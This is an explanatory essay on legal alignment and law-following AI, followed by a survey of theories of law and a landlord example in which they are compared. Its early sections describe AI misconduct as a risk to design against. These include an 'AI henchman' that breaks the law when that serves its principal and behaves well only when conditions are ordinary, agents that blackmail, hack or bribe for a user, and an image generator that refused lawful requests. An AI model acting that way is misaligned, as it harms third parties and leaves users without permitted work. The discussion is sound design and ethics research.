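# Specifying legal norms for AI systems when theories of law disagree

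## What does it mean to build an AI system that follows legal norms, and where do theories of law come in?

Legal alignment is research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to decide how AI systems should behave and make them do so. At present, the companies that build AI systems mostly decide how they should behave. They write a specification, a text or procedure that the system, its trainers or its evaluators use to determine what conduct the company wants, and train the system by grading its outputs against that specification. Researchers in legal alignment want to draw part of the specification from the law.

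A specification for an AI system that follows legal norms has to identify those norms, which are the rules, principles and standards that belong to the law of some place and that require, forbid or permit actions or grant legal powers. Lawyers usually do this without much difficulty, but it is harder to explain what makes a norm part of the law. Philosophers have given several incompatible answers, called theories of law. Most legal work goes on without settling this old disagreement, but it matters in practice when someone has to specify for an AI system what counts as following the law.

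### Three uses of law in alignment

The survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into three pathways. One is to design AI systems to comply with the content of the law. For example, a coding agent building a website to host content would check licences and not copy protected material without permission, and a system marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims about it. Existing statutes address people and companies, so "complying" here usually means following the rules that would bind a human in the system's place, whether or not those rules bind software. Two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, similarly refer to conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a human committed it.

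Another pathway is for an AI system to use lawyers' methods to interpret instructions that are not themselves legal norms. Suppose a developer instructs a system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs certain anonymous social media accounts. Lawyers have long practice in applying vague phrases like this to new facts. They compare earlier cases and ask what purpose the phrase serves, and a system could do the same.

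The remaining pathway treats legal concepts and institutions as a blueprint. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits what an agent may do without authority, sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification, and sets conditions for delegating work to a sub-agent. These rules might suit an AI assistant with access to its user's bank account. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that most writers have seen law as an umpire who calls fouls and have neglected its possible role as a coach. In his example, a user asks for a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the room costs $1,000. Booking it would be legal, but so would booking a cheaper room in the next town. The agent needs a way to work out what its user wants, and legal doctrines on instructions,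 implied terms and loyalty offer one.

The dispute about what makes something law arises mainly when an AI system is meant to follow the content of the law. An engineer who borrows a rule of interpretation or a duty of loyalty as a design idea can use whatever works, whether or not it is law anywhere. The dispute also affects legal methods when the system uses them to determine what a legal norm requires, rather than what its developer meant.

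Legal alignment also differs from the regulation of AI companies. Regulation imposes duties on the people and firms that make, distribute or use AI systems, while legal alignment concerns the design of the system itself. For example, an antitrust authority can bring a case against firms whose pricing systems have colluded, but a legally aligned pricing system would not collude. A developer can attempt legal alignment under existing law, without a new statute or legal rights for AI systems. Doing so does not free the developer from liability for harm, and Kolt and colleagues insist that legal alignment is no substitute for regulation. They expect regulation to help legal alignment, for instance by giving outside researchers access to the specifications and systems they need to test.

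### Law-following AI

The most developed proposal for making AI systems comply with the content of the law concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and do more than produce text or pictures. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the term "law-following AI" now refers to a kind of technology, a policy of requiring that technology in some settings, and the research that supports both.

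A law-following agent refuses illegal orders, and it also refuses to use illegal means to achieve a lawful goal. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival, which law-following agents would refuse to do. A law-following agent looking for a cheaper hotel room also may not blackmail the hotelier or hack the booking system, even if its user would not mind.

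O'Keefe and colleagues call the opposite type an "AI henchman". A henchman is also loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, and it obeys the law much of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. It treats legality as a matter of risk to its principal, and it breaks the law when doing so serves the principal better, all things considered. An observer therefore cannot tell from an AI's good behaviour in ordinary conditions which of the two types it is.

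Researchers call an agent intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends. An agent that is only intent-aligned could act as a henchman, committing crimes because its principal intends them. One remedy is value-alignment, which adds moral constraints that the principal cannot override and that the developer usually chooses. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate a problem with this remedy using Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures when asked for German soldiers of 1943, and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. The requests were lawful, but Google's attempt to build in a value overrode them. A law-following constraint would give an agent no reason to refuse such requests. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this kind of constraint partly because they regard enacted law as a more legitimate source of constraints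 than a company's moral views.

A law-following agent will still do some things that are wrong. For example, a truthful advertisement that plays on the fears of lonely people may break no law, so an agent with no other constraint would write it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, observing that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so, and that the law sometimes compels what a person thinks immoral. They do not claim that law should be the only constraint, and Kolt and colleagues likewise call legal alignment a lower bound for safe and ethical AI.

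The proposal also stops short of requiring perfect obedience to every law, and gives central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law more weight than the rule against jaywalking. It allows an agent to take some legal risk, and it treats the case for law-following agents as strongest where they exercise government power. The proposal goes further than the as-if approach by calling for the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, treating them as "legal actors" that have duties without necessarily having any rights. The difference is smaller for the designer than it looks, because under both approaches the agent needs some way to tell what the law forbids.

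### One false advertisement and four questions

People easily confuse four questions about law: what makes something law, how to read a legal text, how judges should decide cases, and whether anyone ought to obey. A single example can separate them. Suppose a small American firm that sells air purifiers uses an AI agent to write its advertisements. The owner tells the agent to write that a hospital trial proved the purifier removes 99 per cent of airborne viruses, but no trial took place.

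The advertisement is unlawful only if some legal norm forbids it. An obvious candidate is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices in commerce, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a prohibition that the authorities enforce largely after the fact. A theory of law explains why that ban is law when a trade association's code of good advertising, which may say nearly the same, is not. An exclusive positivist points to social facts alone, such as that Congress passed the Act and that officials treat such Acts as binding. An interpretivist holds that moral principles also help determine what the law is. The two will agree about the purifier. They could disagree if no statute covered the case and somebody claimed that a principle of honest dealing, which no legislature had enacted and no court had announced, already made the advertisement unlawful.

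Suppose the owner drops the invented trial and asks instead for the words "tested in a hospital", and a purifier did once stand in a hospital waiting room for a week. The doubt is now about what "deceptive" means, since nobody doubts that the Act is law. Textualists go by the plain meaning of a statute's words, while purposivists ask what the statute was for. These methods of interpretation don't match up with particular theories of law, because two positivists can disagree about textualism and a textualist need not be a positivist.

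Kolt and colleagues list five decisions that face anyone who aligns a system with legal rules, but choosing a theory of law is not among them: the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance and the means of enforcement. Their survey treats positivism and interpretivism mostly as sources of reasoning techniques, alongside textualism and purposivism, so a reader could take all four for rival methods. Positivism is a thesis about what law is, and it recommends no particular way of reading a statute. Treating interpretivism as a method is more understandable, since its defenders think that finding the law always involves a certain kind of reasoning.

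If the authorities take the firm to court, understanding the Act is only part of the judge's job. She also weighs evidence and chooses a remedy. She may have to follow a higher court's ruling that she thinks mistaken, and she has to decide even if the law is unsettled. An account of how judges should do all this is a theory of adjudication. A similar question arises for AI agents, because one tempting instruction is to act on a prediction of what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss that instruction and distinguish it from the theory, which they trace to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that a legal duty is nothing but such a prediction. Even if the theory is false, the prediction could still be a reasonable guide for someone in doubt. In their example, an agent able to bribe the judge could predict with some confidence that the firm would win, but that would not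 make the advertisement any more lawful.

Finally, the owner may know that the law forbids the invented trial and still wonder whether she ought to obey it. Perhaps the purifier is harmless and the extra sales would save twelve jobs. This is a moral question, and the advertisement would be illegal even if the answer favoured her. The question becomes much harder when laws are oppressive. Kolt and colleagues mention two old debates about whether an unjust law can be law at all and whether citizens have a moral duty to comply with laws that come from an illegitimate authority. Taking a position in one debate doesn't commit a person to a position in the other. Someone can think that a wicked statute is valid law which nobody should obey, or deny that it is law and still advise people to comply because resistance would get people killed.

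Not every philosopher thinks the four questions can be cleanly separated. If moral principles help determine what the law is, as interpretivists hold, then a view about the nature of law already implies a good deal about how to read statutes and how judges should decide cases. This is a link between the answers, and we can assess it only if we first distinguish the questions.

### Where an engineer meets the question

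A practising lawyer can go a whole career without asking what makes something law, but people building an AI system to follow the law face the question early, because someone has to label conduct as lawful or unlawful at several stages.

Training is one such stage. Human annotators, or another AI model, grade the system's outputs, and training makes outputs with good grades more likely. If annotators consistently mark advertisements with invented trials as unlawful, the system should learn to avoid producing them. Kolt and colleagues recommend annotation processes designed for this purpose. But an annotator told to "mark what is illegal" still needs a standard for deciding what is illegal. Two annotators may disagree over the unwritten principle of honest dealing, and a majority vote will produce a label without showing whether they disagreed about the facts, the meaning of a word or what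 counts as law.

Developers face a version of the same problem when they choose their source texts. Kolt and colleagues report that Anthropic's original constitution for its model Claude (a list of principles used in training, not a constitution in the legal sense) drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a United Nations General Assembly declaration, and on Apple's terms of service. A developer who wanted to use only law would have to decide whether either text counted as law.

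AI systems also need a standard for refusals. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, required them to "comply with applicable laws". The rule is sensible, but it leaves open how to tell which norms are laws. A filter that screens requests or actions for illegality has to allow or block each one, even where a careful lawyer would say that the law is unsettled.

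O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that in some high-stakes settings nobody should deploy an agent until it reaches a minimum score on a test of law-following. The answer key for such a test reflects somebody's view of the law. For example, a test might have 500 cases and a pass mark of 95 per cent, with rival theories disagreeing about 20 of the cases. An agent that treats the conduct in all 20 as permitted and gets 465 of the other 480 right would pass with 97 per cent if the key lists that conduct as permitted, but fail with 93 per cent if the key lists it as forbidden.

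How often this would happen is a separate question. O'Keefe and colleagues point to widespread agreement that the authoritative sources of American law are the Constitution, statutes, regulations and decided cases, and they are right that ethics has nothing comparable. That agreement will be enough for an engineer to handle the invented hospital trial and a great many cases like it. It helps less with the unwritten principle, because people who agree that statutes and cases are sources of law can still disagree about whether moral principles add anything to them.

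Whoever writes the labels, filters and answer key needs a standard for what the law requires, but philosophers of law disagree about what determines this. If the standard relies on one theory, people who hold another can object that the system follows something other than the law. Without a theory, the engineer needs some other way to distinguish legal norms from other norms.

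## What do the rival theories say the law is?

Every society with a legal system needs some way to tell its laws from its manners, morals and customs. Philosophers in the English-speaking world who ask how this works usually begin with H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), whether to repair his account or replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001, last revised 2025) divides these philosophers into two camps. Positivists, like Hart, hold that law rests on social facts, which are facts about what people (above all officials) do, believe and accept. Non-positivists hold that moral facts also play a part. Positivists agree that legal systems forbid murder and theft partly for moral reasons, but they deny that a norm counts as law simply because it is morally good, or fails to count simply because it is bad.

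### Hart and the rule of recognition

Hart argued against John Austin's nineteenth-century theory that laws are a sovereign's orders, backed by threats, to people in the habit of obeying. In Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a gunman orders a man to hand over his money. The victim is obliged to pay, since he will suffer if he refuses, but nobody would say he has an obligation to pay. Austin's theory also fits badly with laws that give people powers, such as the rules for making a valid will, which do not order anyone to make one.

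An obligation requires a rule, and Hart thinks a rule is more than a habit. He imagines an observer who watches a busy street and notes that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. The observer could predict the traffic well and still miss that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. A person can take this attitude towards a rule without thinking the rule morally admirable.

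Primary rules require people to do things or refrain from them. Hart thinks a small, close-knit community could live by primary rules alone, but a larger one would have problems. People who disagreed about the rules would have no text or official to consult. They could not change a rule deliberately, and quarrels over whether somebody had broken one might never end. His remedy is secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules. A rule of recognition identifies which primary rules belong to the system, rules of change allow people to make and repeal them, and rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide whether somebody has broken one.

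The rule of recognition determines what counts as law. In an early society it might have referred to a list carved on a monument. In a modern state it ranks several sources, such as a constitution, statutes and decided cases. Hart's next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, traces the validity of a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes that final rule valid, just as nobody could check whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long. The rule exists because courts and officials use it as their common standard, though they seldom state it and nobody enacted it. According to Gardner, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, officials gradually and accidentally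 develop the rule while they think they are only applying it.

By this test, the Federal Trade Commission Act is law and a trade association's code of good advertising is not. The code may be wiser and better drafted, but positivists hold that a policy's wisdom or justice is never enough to make it law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains.

Valid rules still leave some cases unsettled. A rule that keeps vehicles out of a park plainly covers cars and buses, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty open texture, and in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he explains why better drafting cannot remove it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until a case like the toy car arises, they have not decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. Rules for interpreting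 statutes do not solve the problem, because they also consist of general words. Sometimes a legislature leaves a standard open on purpose, by requiring a "fair rate" or reasonable care, so a driver may learn only afterwards, from a court, how careful he should have been.

Somebody has to choose in all these cases. The choice need not be arbitrary, since a judge can compare the toy car with the clear cases and consider what the rule is for. But Hart thinks the existing law did not contain the answer, so the judge who supplies it is partly making law. Ronald Dworkin built much of his theory on rejecting this view.

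### Raz's argument from authority

Hart came to accept that officials could adopt moral tests for deciding what counts as law. Joseph Raz, the best-known exclusive positivist, argued that this is impossible in any society. His sources thesis is that we can identify the existence and content of every law from social facts, such as who enacted what and in which words, without moral argument. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) contrasts this with two other views. On the incorporation thesis, law also includes any moral truths that its social sources bring in, and on the coherence thesis, it also includes the best moral justification of the law that comes from those sources.

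Raz defended the sources thesis in "Authority, Law and Morality" (1985). His argument starts from how officials speak on the law's behalf. They tell people that they have duties, rather than just threatening them, and so claim legitimate authority over them. Raz does not assume that this claim is true, and many governments have no legitimate authority. But he thinks law must at least be the sort of thing that could have it. A storm could not, because although it changes what people have reason to do, it gives them no directives. Law must therefore have whatever something needs to be capable of having authority.

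The next step is an account of authority, which rests on three theses. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma, 2006) sets them out, and Raz illustrates them with an arbitrator. Suppose two business partners are parting ways and ask an arbitrator to divide their stock.

- **The dependence thesis.** The arbitrator should base her ruling on reasons that already apply to the partners, such as what each of them paid in and what they promised each other. She should not decide by what would benefit her or by tossing a coin.
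- **The normal justification thesis.** Her authority is legitimate if the partners will act more in line with those reasons by following her ruling than by trying to work out the right division themselves. A speed limit can have legitimate authority in the same way, if drivers who keep to it choose safer speeds than they would by judging each stretch of road for themselves.
- **The pre-emption thesis.** Her ruling replaces the partners' own weighing of those reasons. A partner who treats it as one more consideration, to set against his belief that he deserves a larger share, has not accepted her authority. He can go on thinking the ruling mistaken, but he has to act on it.

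The normal justification thesis supports the pre-emption thesis. If the arbitrator judges the reasons better than the partners do, they lose the benefit of her judgement if they reweigh those reasons themselves, because they bring back the mistakes she was there to prevent.

If the arbitrator announces after a week of hearings, "Divide the stock fairly," the partners still have to settle the question they brought to her before they can know what she has ordered. Her ruling can guide them only if they can identify it without reopening that question, and only if it expresses somebody's view about what they should do. Raz thinks the same is true of law. If people could identify a norm only by working out what morality requires, it would give them no guidance beyond their own moral reasoning, so it could not have authority over them. Nor could a moral principle that nobody had ever laid down.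 Since law has to be capable of authority, it cannot include either kind of norm. If the argument is sound, it would apply equally to an AI agent that looked to the law for instructions.

The argument's premise that every legal norm works like a directive is open to doubt, because customary rules, for example, may develop without anyone issuing them. Himma's title expresses a familiar complaint about the normal justification thesis, that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to command. This complaint weakens the sources thesis less than it might seem to. The argument requires that people can identify authoritative rulings without reopening the dispute, and they could do so even if legitimate authority also required something more, such as consent.

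*Is Raz's Critique Correct?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer to challenge Raz's whole picture of authority. On Gadamer's view, people accept an authority because they recognise its judgement as better than their own and believe its pronouncements could, in principle, be justified to them. Reasoning about a law's justification would then be a way of respecting its authority. This view may describe how people come to trust a good judge or doctor, but it does not help the partners who still do not know how to divide their stock. The challenge does show that Raz's conclusion depends on a particular view of what authority is for, which an interpretivist need not share.

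### Why judges can use moral standards that are not law

The sources thesis seems to conflict with what happens in court, where judges constantly discuss fairness and justice. Raz responds by distinguishing law from adjudication. In his view, finding out what the law is requires no moral reasoning, but deciding a case according to law often does, because the law may require judges to apply standards that are not part of it. An English court may have to decide a contract dispute under French law, but this does not make French law part of English law. Similarly, a statute can require a judge to apply a moral standard without making that standard law.

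Section 2-302 of the American Uniform Commercial Code allows courts to refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract. An exclusive positivist can say that the section gives courts this power and requires them to use moral judgement in exercising it. For the positivist, the law does not settle whether a particular type of clause is unconscionable until a court has ruled on it, and the ruling creates new law. *Controversial Propositions of Law and the Positivist Embarrassment* disputes this, arguing that section 2-302 gives judges no more discretion than a less general section would. On that view, a judge who finds a clause unconscionable is discovering that it was already unenforceable before anyone went to court.

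The judge may write the same order on either view, but on Raz's view she has sometimes imposed a duty on a person who did not have it when he acted. According to Stavropoulos (2017), this was Dworkin's central complaint against positivism. Dworkin thought that judges have a duty to use moral judgement because moral principles already help to ground people's legal rights, and that positivists mistake this for the creation of new, retroactive duties. A positivist can reply that section 2-302 gave merchants fair warning that a court might strike out a harsh clause, though it did not specify which clauses. This is a good reply where a statute gives a warning, but a weaker one where no statute does.

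### Inclusive positivism

Inclusive positivists accept Hart's framework and deny that it excludes moral tests. If a country's officials treat statutes that violate equality as invalid, and they mean real equality rather than someone's past opinion about it, then equality is one of that country's tests for law. Jules Coleman, Wil Waluchow and Matthew Kramer have defended versions of this view, and Hart endorsed it in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. The view is still positivist because the moral test applies only as a result of what officials do, so another country might have no such test, and this one could abandon it.

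Some of them answer Raz by denying that all law has to fit his model of authority. Others accept the model and argue that it leaves room for a limited moral test. Suppose the arbitrator awards one partner 60 per cent of the stock and the other 40, unless this would leave either destitute. The partners have to think about what counts as destitution, but they don't have to reopen the question of who paid in what, so her ruling still gives them useful guidance. Similarly, a constitution could make equality a condition of validity while statutes continued to settle most of the questions people need settled.

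Coleman also separates what makes a norm law from how people learn that it is law. A moral test might determine which statutes are valid even if most citizens learn the law from official publications and lawyers' advice. He argues that authority requires that people can identify the law, but not that they do so by applying the test that makes it law.

These answers weaken Raz's argument, but he can redescribe every example that inclusive positivists offer. If they say that a statute was never valid because it violated equality, he can reply that it was valid and that the constitution empowers courts to strike it down on moral grounds. Hart thought that the choice between these descriptions might depend on whether moral judgements can be objectively true, which is a question outside legal philosophy. If they cannot, a constitution that refers to equality does not identify any pre-existing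 legal limit and can only direct judges to make law using their own moral views.

### Riggs v. Palmer and the role of principles

In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a teenager in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, fearing that the old man would change a will that left Elmer most of the estate. The will met every requirement of the statute on wills, which contained no exception for murderers. The grandfather's daughters sued, and in 1889 the state's highest court ruled for them in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Judge Earl, for the majority, relied on the maxim that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented because he thought that the legislature had settled how a will could lose its effect and that the court had no power to add to Elmer's punishment by taking away his inheritance.

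Dworkin used the case in 1967 to argue that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, so if a statute requires two witnesses, a will with one is invalid. A principle has weight, and other considerations can outweigh it without refuting it. For example, the law lets a trespasser who stays on land for enough years become its owner, despite the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin also thought that such principles get their standing more from a sense among lawyers and the public that they are appropriate than from any legislature or court that laid them down.

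Pomona College's teaching notes, *Dworkin on Hart*, present the argument as a dilemma. If principles are not part of the law, the court took away an inheritance Elmer had a legal right to and applied a new rule to him after the event. If they are part of the law, a test based on sources such as enactment fails to identify them.

Exclusive positivists such as Raz can reply that earlier courts had already relied on the maxim, so it had a source, and that a judge who relies on a principle with no source is making law. Inclusive positivists can reply that American officials accept certain moral principles as law, which is a social fact about the United States and not evidence about law everywhere. In a passage from the postscript that Shapiro quotes, Hart concedes that he made "a serious mistake" in not stressing that principles can count toward a decision without settling it, but he denies ever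 having claimed that legal systems contain only all-or-nothing standards.

On its own, the argument from principles defeats only a version of positivism in which every law is a conclusive rule. Crummey (2025), in *The Principle of Legality*, a defence of non-positivism, thinks the argument was never the best way to understand Dworkin. Someone who says that the law contains principles as well as rules still pictures law as a collection of norms and is arguing about what it contains, and Crummey thinks Dworkin was rejecting that picture.

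### When judges disagree about what makes something law

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin developed a different argument. Two lawyers may disagree about the law because one has missed a recent statute, and looking it up will settle the matter. But Earl and Gray had read the same will, statute and precedents, and still disagreed about what the law was in light of them. Dworkin calls this a theoretical disagreement because it concerns the grounds of law, the facts that make a legal claim true.

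Hart's theory has difficulty explaining such disagreements. On his account, the rule of recognition exists because officials share a practice. If judges disagree about whether a plain text prevails over an unwritten maxim, they have no shared practice on that point, and it seems to follow that there is no law on it. But Earl and Gray both wrote as if the law already had an answer and the other judge had got it wrong. Neither wrote that the law left the question open and that the court should choose.

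Brian Leiter, a positivist who replied to Dworkin in 2009, thinks that such disagreements are too rare to decide between theories of law. Most legal questions never reach a court, because lawyers can tell their clients the answer. Leiter regards this widespread agreement as the main fact that a theory of law has to explain, and positivism explains it well, since officials share criteria and apply them. In the few remaining cases, he says, judges may sincerely but wrongly believe that the law has an answer, or they may know that they are making law and prefer not to admit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other positivists say that judges in these cases are filling gaps or arguing about what the law ought to be, even when they talk about what it is.

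An interpretivist can reply that judges can agree on answers without agreeing on criteria. The words of a statute, its drafters' intentions and its purpose usually support the same answer. A judge who relies on the text and a judge who relies on the purpose will therefore agree in thousands of cases, and will discover that they use different tests only in a case like Elmer Palmer's. If so, the large number of easy cases is evidence for neither theory. The interpretivist can also object that Leiter's explanations imply that experienced judges are either wrong or lying about what they are doing, which is an odd conclusion for a theory that takes the participants' point of view so seriously.

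This second objection is less damaging than the first. People often follow practices they cannot describe correctly, as native speakers do with grammar, and judges have an obvious motive for denying that they make law. Leiter's reply therefore keeps positivism tenable, but only if we stop accepting judges' own accounts of what they are doing in hard cases. Interpretivists can accept those accounts, but they then have to explain how the law can contain an answer that officials do not agree on.

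### Fit and justification

Dworkin argues that finding the law always requires interpretation. A claim about someone's legal rights is true if it follows from the principles that give the "best constructive interpretation of the community's legal practice". An interpretation must fit the practice by accounting for most of the community's statutes and decisions. It must also justify the practice by showing it in the best moral light that those statutes and decisions allow.

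One of Dworkin's examples is an English case. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when her husband and children were in a road accident. She heard about it some two hours later and went to the hospital, where she learned that one daughter had died and saw the injuries of the others. She sued the drivers for psychological harm. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw an accident happen or came upon it at the scene. Those decisions fit both a narrow principle, that only people at the scene can recover damages, and a broader one, that careless drivers must pay for any harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A principle that nobody can ever recover for psychological harm would not fit them.

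The judge cannot choose between the two surviving principles on fit alone, and so has to ask which better justifies the decisions. That depends on whether there is any good moral reason to treat a mother differently because she saw her family in a hospital instead of at the roadside. Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge with unlimited time and ability, settles on foreseeability. According to a passage quoted in *Law, Moral Facts and Interpretation* (2019), he concludes that the law is already in Mrs McLoughlin's favour, not that she deserves to win although the law is silent.

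The method is harder to apply when one principle fits past decisions better and another is morally more attractive, because it is unclear how many of those decisions a judge may dismiss as mistakes for the sake of a better justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* traces this problem to a hybrid reading of Dworkin. On that reading, institutions first create norms by announcing them, and the interpreter then adjusts these norms in light of moral principles. But the interpreter has no common scale for comparing consistency with moral merit. It is also unclear why the adjusted norms should count as "the law" when the adjustment could be treated as a recommendation to judges about hard cases, which a positivist could accept.

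On a purer version, which avoids the two stages, an event such as a vote in a legislature or a court order does not create a legal norm by itself. Moral principles explain why such events affect people's rights and determine how they do so. For instance, fairness requires warning people before punishing them, which is a reason to give great weight to the plain words of a criminal statute. An elected assembly's right to shape the law might be a reason to give weight to what its members intended. On this view, a legal duty can differ from what the institution announced, although the same moral considerations will often make the two coincide.

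On both versions, an entire legal community could be wrong about its law because it was wrong about morality. Critics find this hard to believe. Interpretivists may find it less strange, since lawyers already accept that a supreme court can be wrong about the law and that everyone can follow its mistake for decades. Interpretivists still have difficulty with Raz's objection that people who have to reason morally to find the law get no independent guidance from it.

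### Law as part of morality

Some philosophers influenced by Dworkin's last books go further and hold that law and morality are a single system. Mark Greenberg's moral impact theory is the most developed version. Before a country adopts a rule of the road, nobody has a moral duty to drive on the left. After the legislature chooses the left and people begin to rely on the choice, anyone who drives on the right endangers others and does wrong. Greenberg holds that the law consists of the moral obligations that result in this way from the actions of legal institutions. Dworkin asks which principles would best justify the practice, while Greenberg asks what people morally owe one another given what those institutions have done.

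*In What Sense Is Law a Moral Practice?* (Watson, 2024) discusses an example that poses a problem for the one-system view. A driver in a hurry reaches a stop sign on an empty plain, with no other car in sight. Most people would say that the law requires her to stop, and then wonder whether she really ought to. On the one-system view this makes little sense, because establishing what the law requires of her already establishes what she morally ought to do. Defenders can say that people normally use the sign as a rule of thumb for their legal duties, and rules of thumb sometimes fail. They can also say that she has a legal and moral duty to stop, but that her urgent errand outweighs it.

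Watson, reviewing a 2023 book by Scott Hershovitz, thinks it sometimes moves from a modest claim to a surprising one. The modest claim, which nearly everyone accepts, is that enacting a statute can change what people morally owe each other. The surprising claim, which does not follow, is that legal duties simply are moral duties. As Watson reconstructs it, Hershovitz's argument also needs the premise that "law", in the sense that matters to philosophy, refers to norms that people really ought to follow and that courts may enforce. A positivist has no reason to grant this. *Law, Moral Facts and Interpretation* argues against Greenberg from Dworkin's side that the one-system view becomes an implausible kind of natural law theory once Greenberg drops Dworkin's account of interpretation.

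Crummey, who defends the view that law is a domain of morality, thinks the two camps are asking different questions. He compares two theories of promising. Raz starts with what people understand a promise to be, the communication of an intention to bind oneself, and then asks when one succeeds. T. M. Scanlon starts with the moral wrong of deceiving people whose expectations one has raised, and uses it to work out which promises bind. Positivists approach law as Raz approaches promises, by analysing a shared concept. Crummey's non-positivist follows Scanlon and asks what moral difference a statute or judgment makes. If he is right, the argument about what law is comes partly from a disagreement about what legal philosophy is for. The dispute would remain, because the two approaches can still lead to different conclusions about a particular person's legal duties.

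### Natural law and the prediction theory

Natural law theory is much older than positivism, and the slogan most often linked to it is that an unjust law is not a law. John Finnis, its leading modern defender, makes a subtler claim in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He distinguishes central from defective cases of law. In the central case, law coordinates a community for the common good in a way that gives reasonable people reason to obey. An unjust statute that meets the system's tests of validity can still be law, but only in the way an invalid argument is still an argument. Finnis can therefore agree with a positivist about which statutes are law in most cases. Their disagreement grows only over wicked laws, the subject of Hart's debate with Lon Fuller.

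Oliver Wendell Holmes, by contrast, defined law in 1897 as prophecies of what courts would do in fact. He proposed looking at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts are likely to do to him. Some of the American legal realists who followed him adopted the same outlook because they had concluded that the facts of the cases and the judges' views of policy explain decisions better than formal rules do.

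Hart raises several objections to the prediction theory in his discussion of obligation. A man who has fled the country can still have a duty to report for military service, even though he has no chance of being punished. The theory also leaves out that people treat the breach of a rule as a reason for punishment, and not only as a sign that punishment is likely. And it cannot describe what a judge does when she asks whether a statute is valid, because she is looking for a reason for her decision and a forecast of her own behaviour would not give her one. These objections defeat the theory as an account of what law is, but they do not rule out using prediction as a practical guide.

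The theories differ on three points that matter to someone who has to identify the laws of a place: what makes a norm law, whether identifying the law takes moral reasoning, and what follows when statutes, precedents and other sources give no answer.

| Theory | What makes a norm law | Is moral reasoning needed to find it? | What happens when the sources run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive positivism (Raz) | Social facts alone, such as enactment or a court's ruling | No, though judges may need it to decide cases | The law is unsettled, and a judge who decides the case makes new law |
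| Inclusive positivism (late Hart, Coleman, Waluchow) | Tests that officials accept, which may include moral ones | Only where officials have adopted a moral test | An accepted moral test may supply an answer; otherwise the judge makes new law |
| Interpretivism (Dworkin) | The principles that best fit and justify the community's legal practice | Yes, always in principle, though easy cases hide it | The principles usually still give an answer, which the judge has to find |
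| Moral impact theory (Greenberg) | The effect of legal institutions' actions on people's moral obligations | Yes | The law is whatever obligations those actions have produced, even if no text states them |
| Natural law (Finnis) | Enactment or another accepted source, but a norm is fully law only if it serves the common good | Not to find valid rules, but yes to tell central from defective cases | Those with authority choose among reasonable options for the common good |
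| Prediction theory (Holmes) | The likelihood that courts will act on it | No, except to predict judges who reason morally | The law is the best forecast of what a court would do |

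## In which cases would the theories give an AI system different instructions?

Lawyers who hold rival theories of law usually give a client the same advice. A designer who wants an AI system to follow the law therefore needs to know when the choice of theory would change what the system does. One way to find out is to list some things a single system might do and derive each theory's verdict on them, meaning whether each act is legally required, permitted, forbidden or unsettled if the theory is true.

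Suppose a landlord in an American state uses an AI agent to manage forty flats. The agent writes the listings, drafts the leases, collects the rent and answers tenants' messages. The landlord has told it to earn as much as it can within the law. The state and its laws are imaginary but resemble real ones.

### Lying about the heating

The agent's maintenance log shows that the boiler in one flat is broken. A prospective tenant asks about the heating, and the agent could reply that it works perfectly. A state statute forbids landlords to make false statements about a flat's condition in order to let it, and courts have awarded damages under the statute for decades.

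The lie is forbidden under every theory. For an exclusive positivist, it is enough that the legislature enacted the statute and officials treat its enactments as law. An inclusive positivist would agree, and if officials also tested statutes against moral standards, the ban on lying to tenants would pass. An interpretivist would look for principles that explain why the statute affects people's rights, such as the legislature's authority to protect tenants. She would also find that a principle against tricking people into contracts fits both the statute and older case law on fraud.

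Greenberg's moral impact theory needs a little more argument. Lying to the tenant was wrong before the legislature passed the statute, so a defender would have to identify something the statute changed, such as the compensation a landlord owes or how far tenants can reasonably rely on what a landlord tells them.

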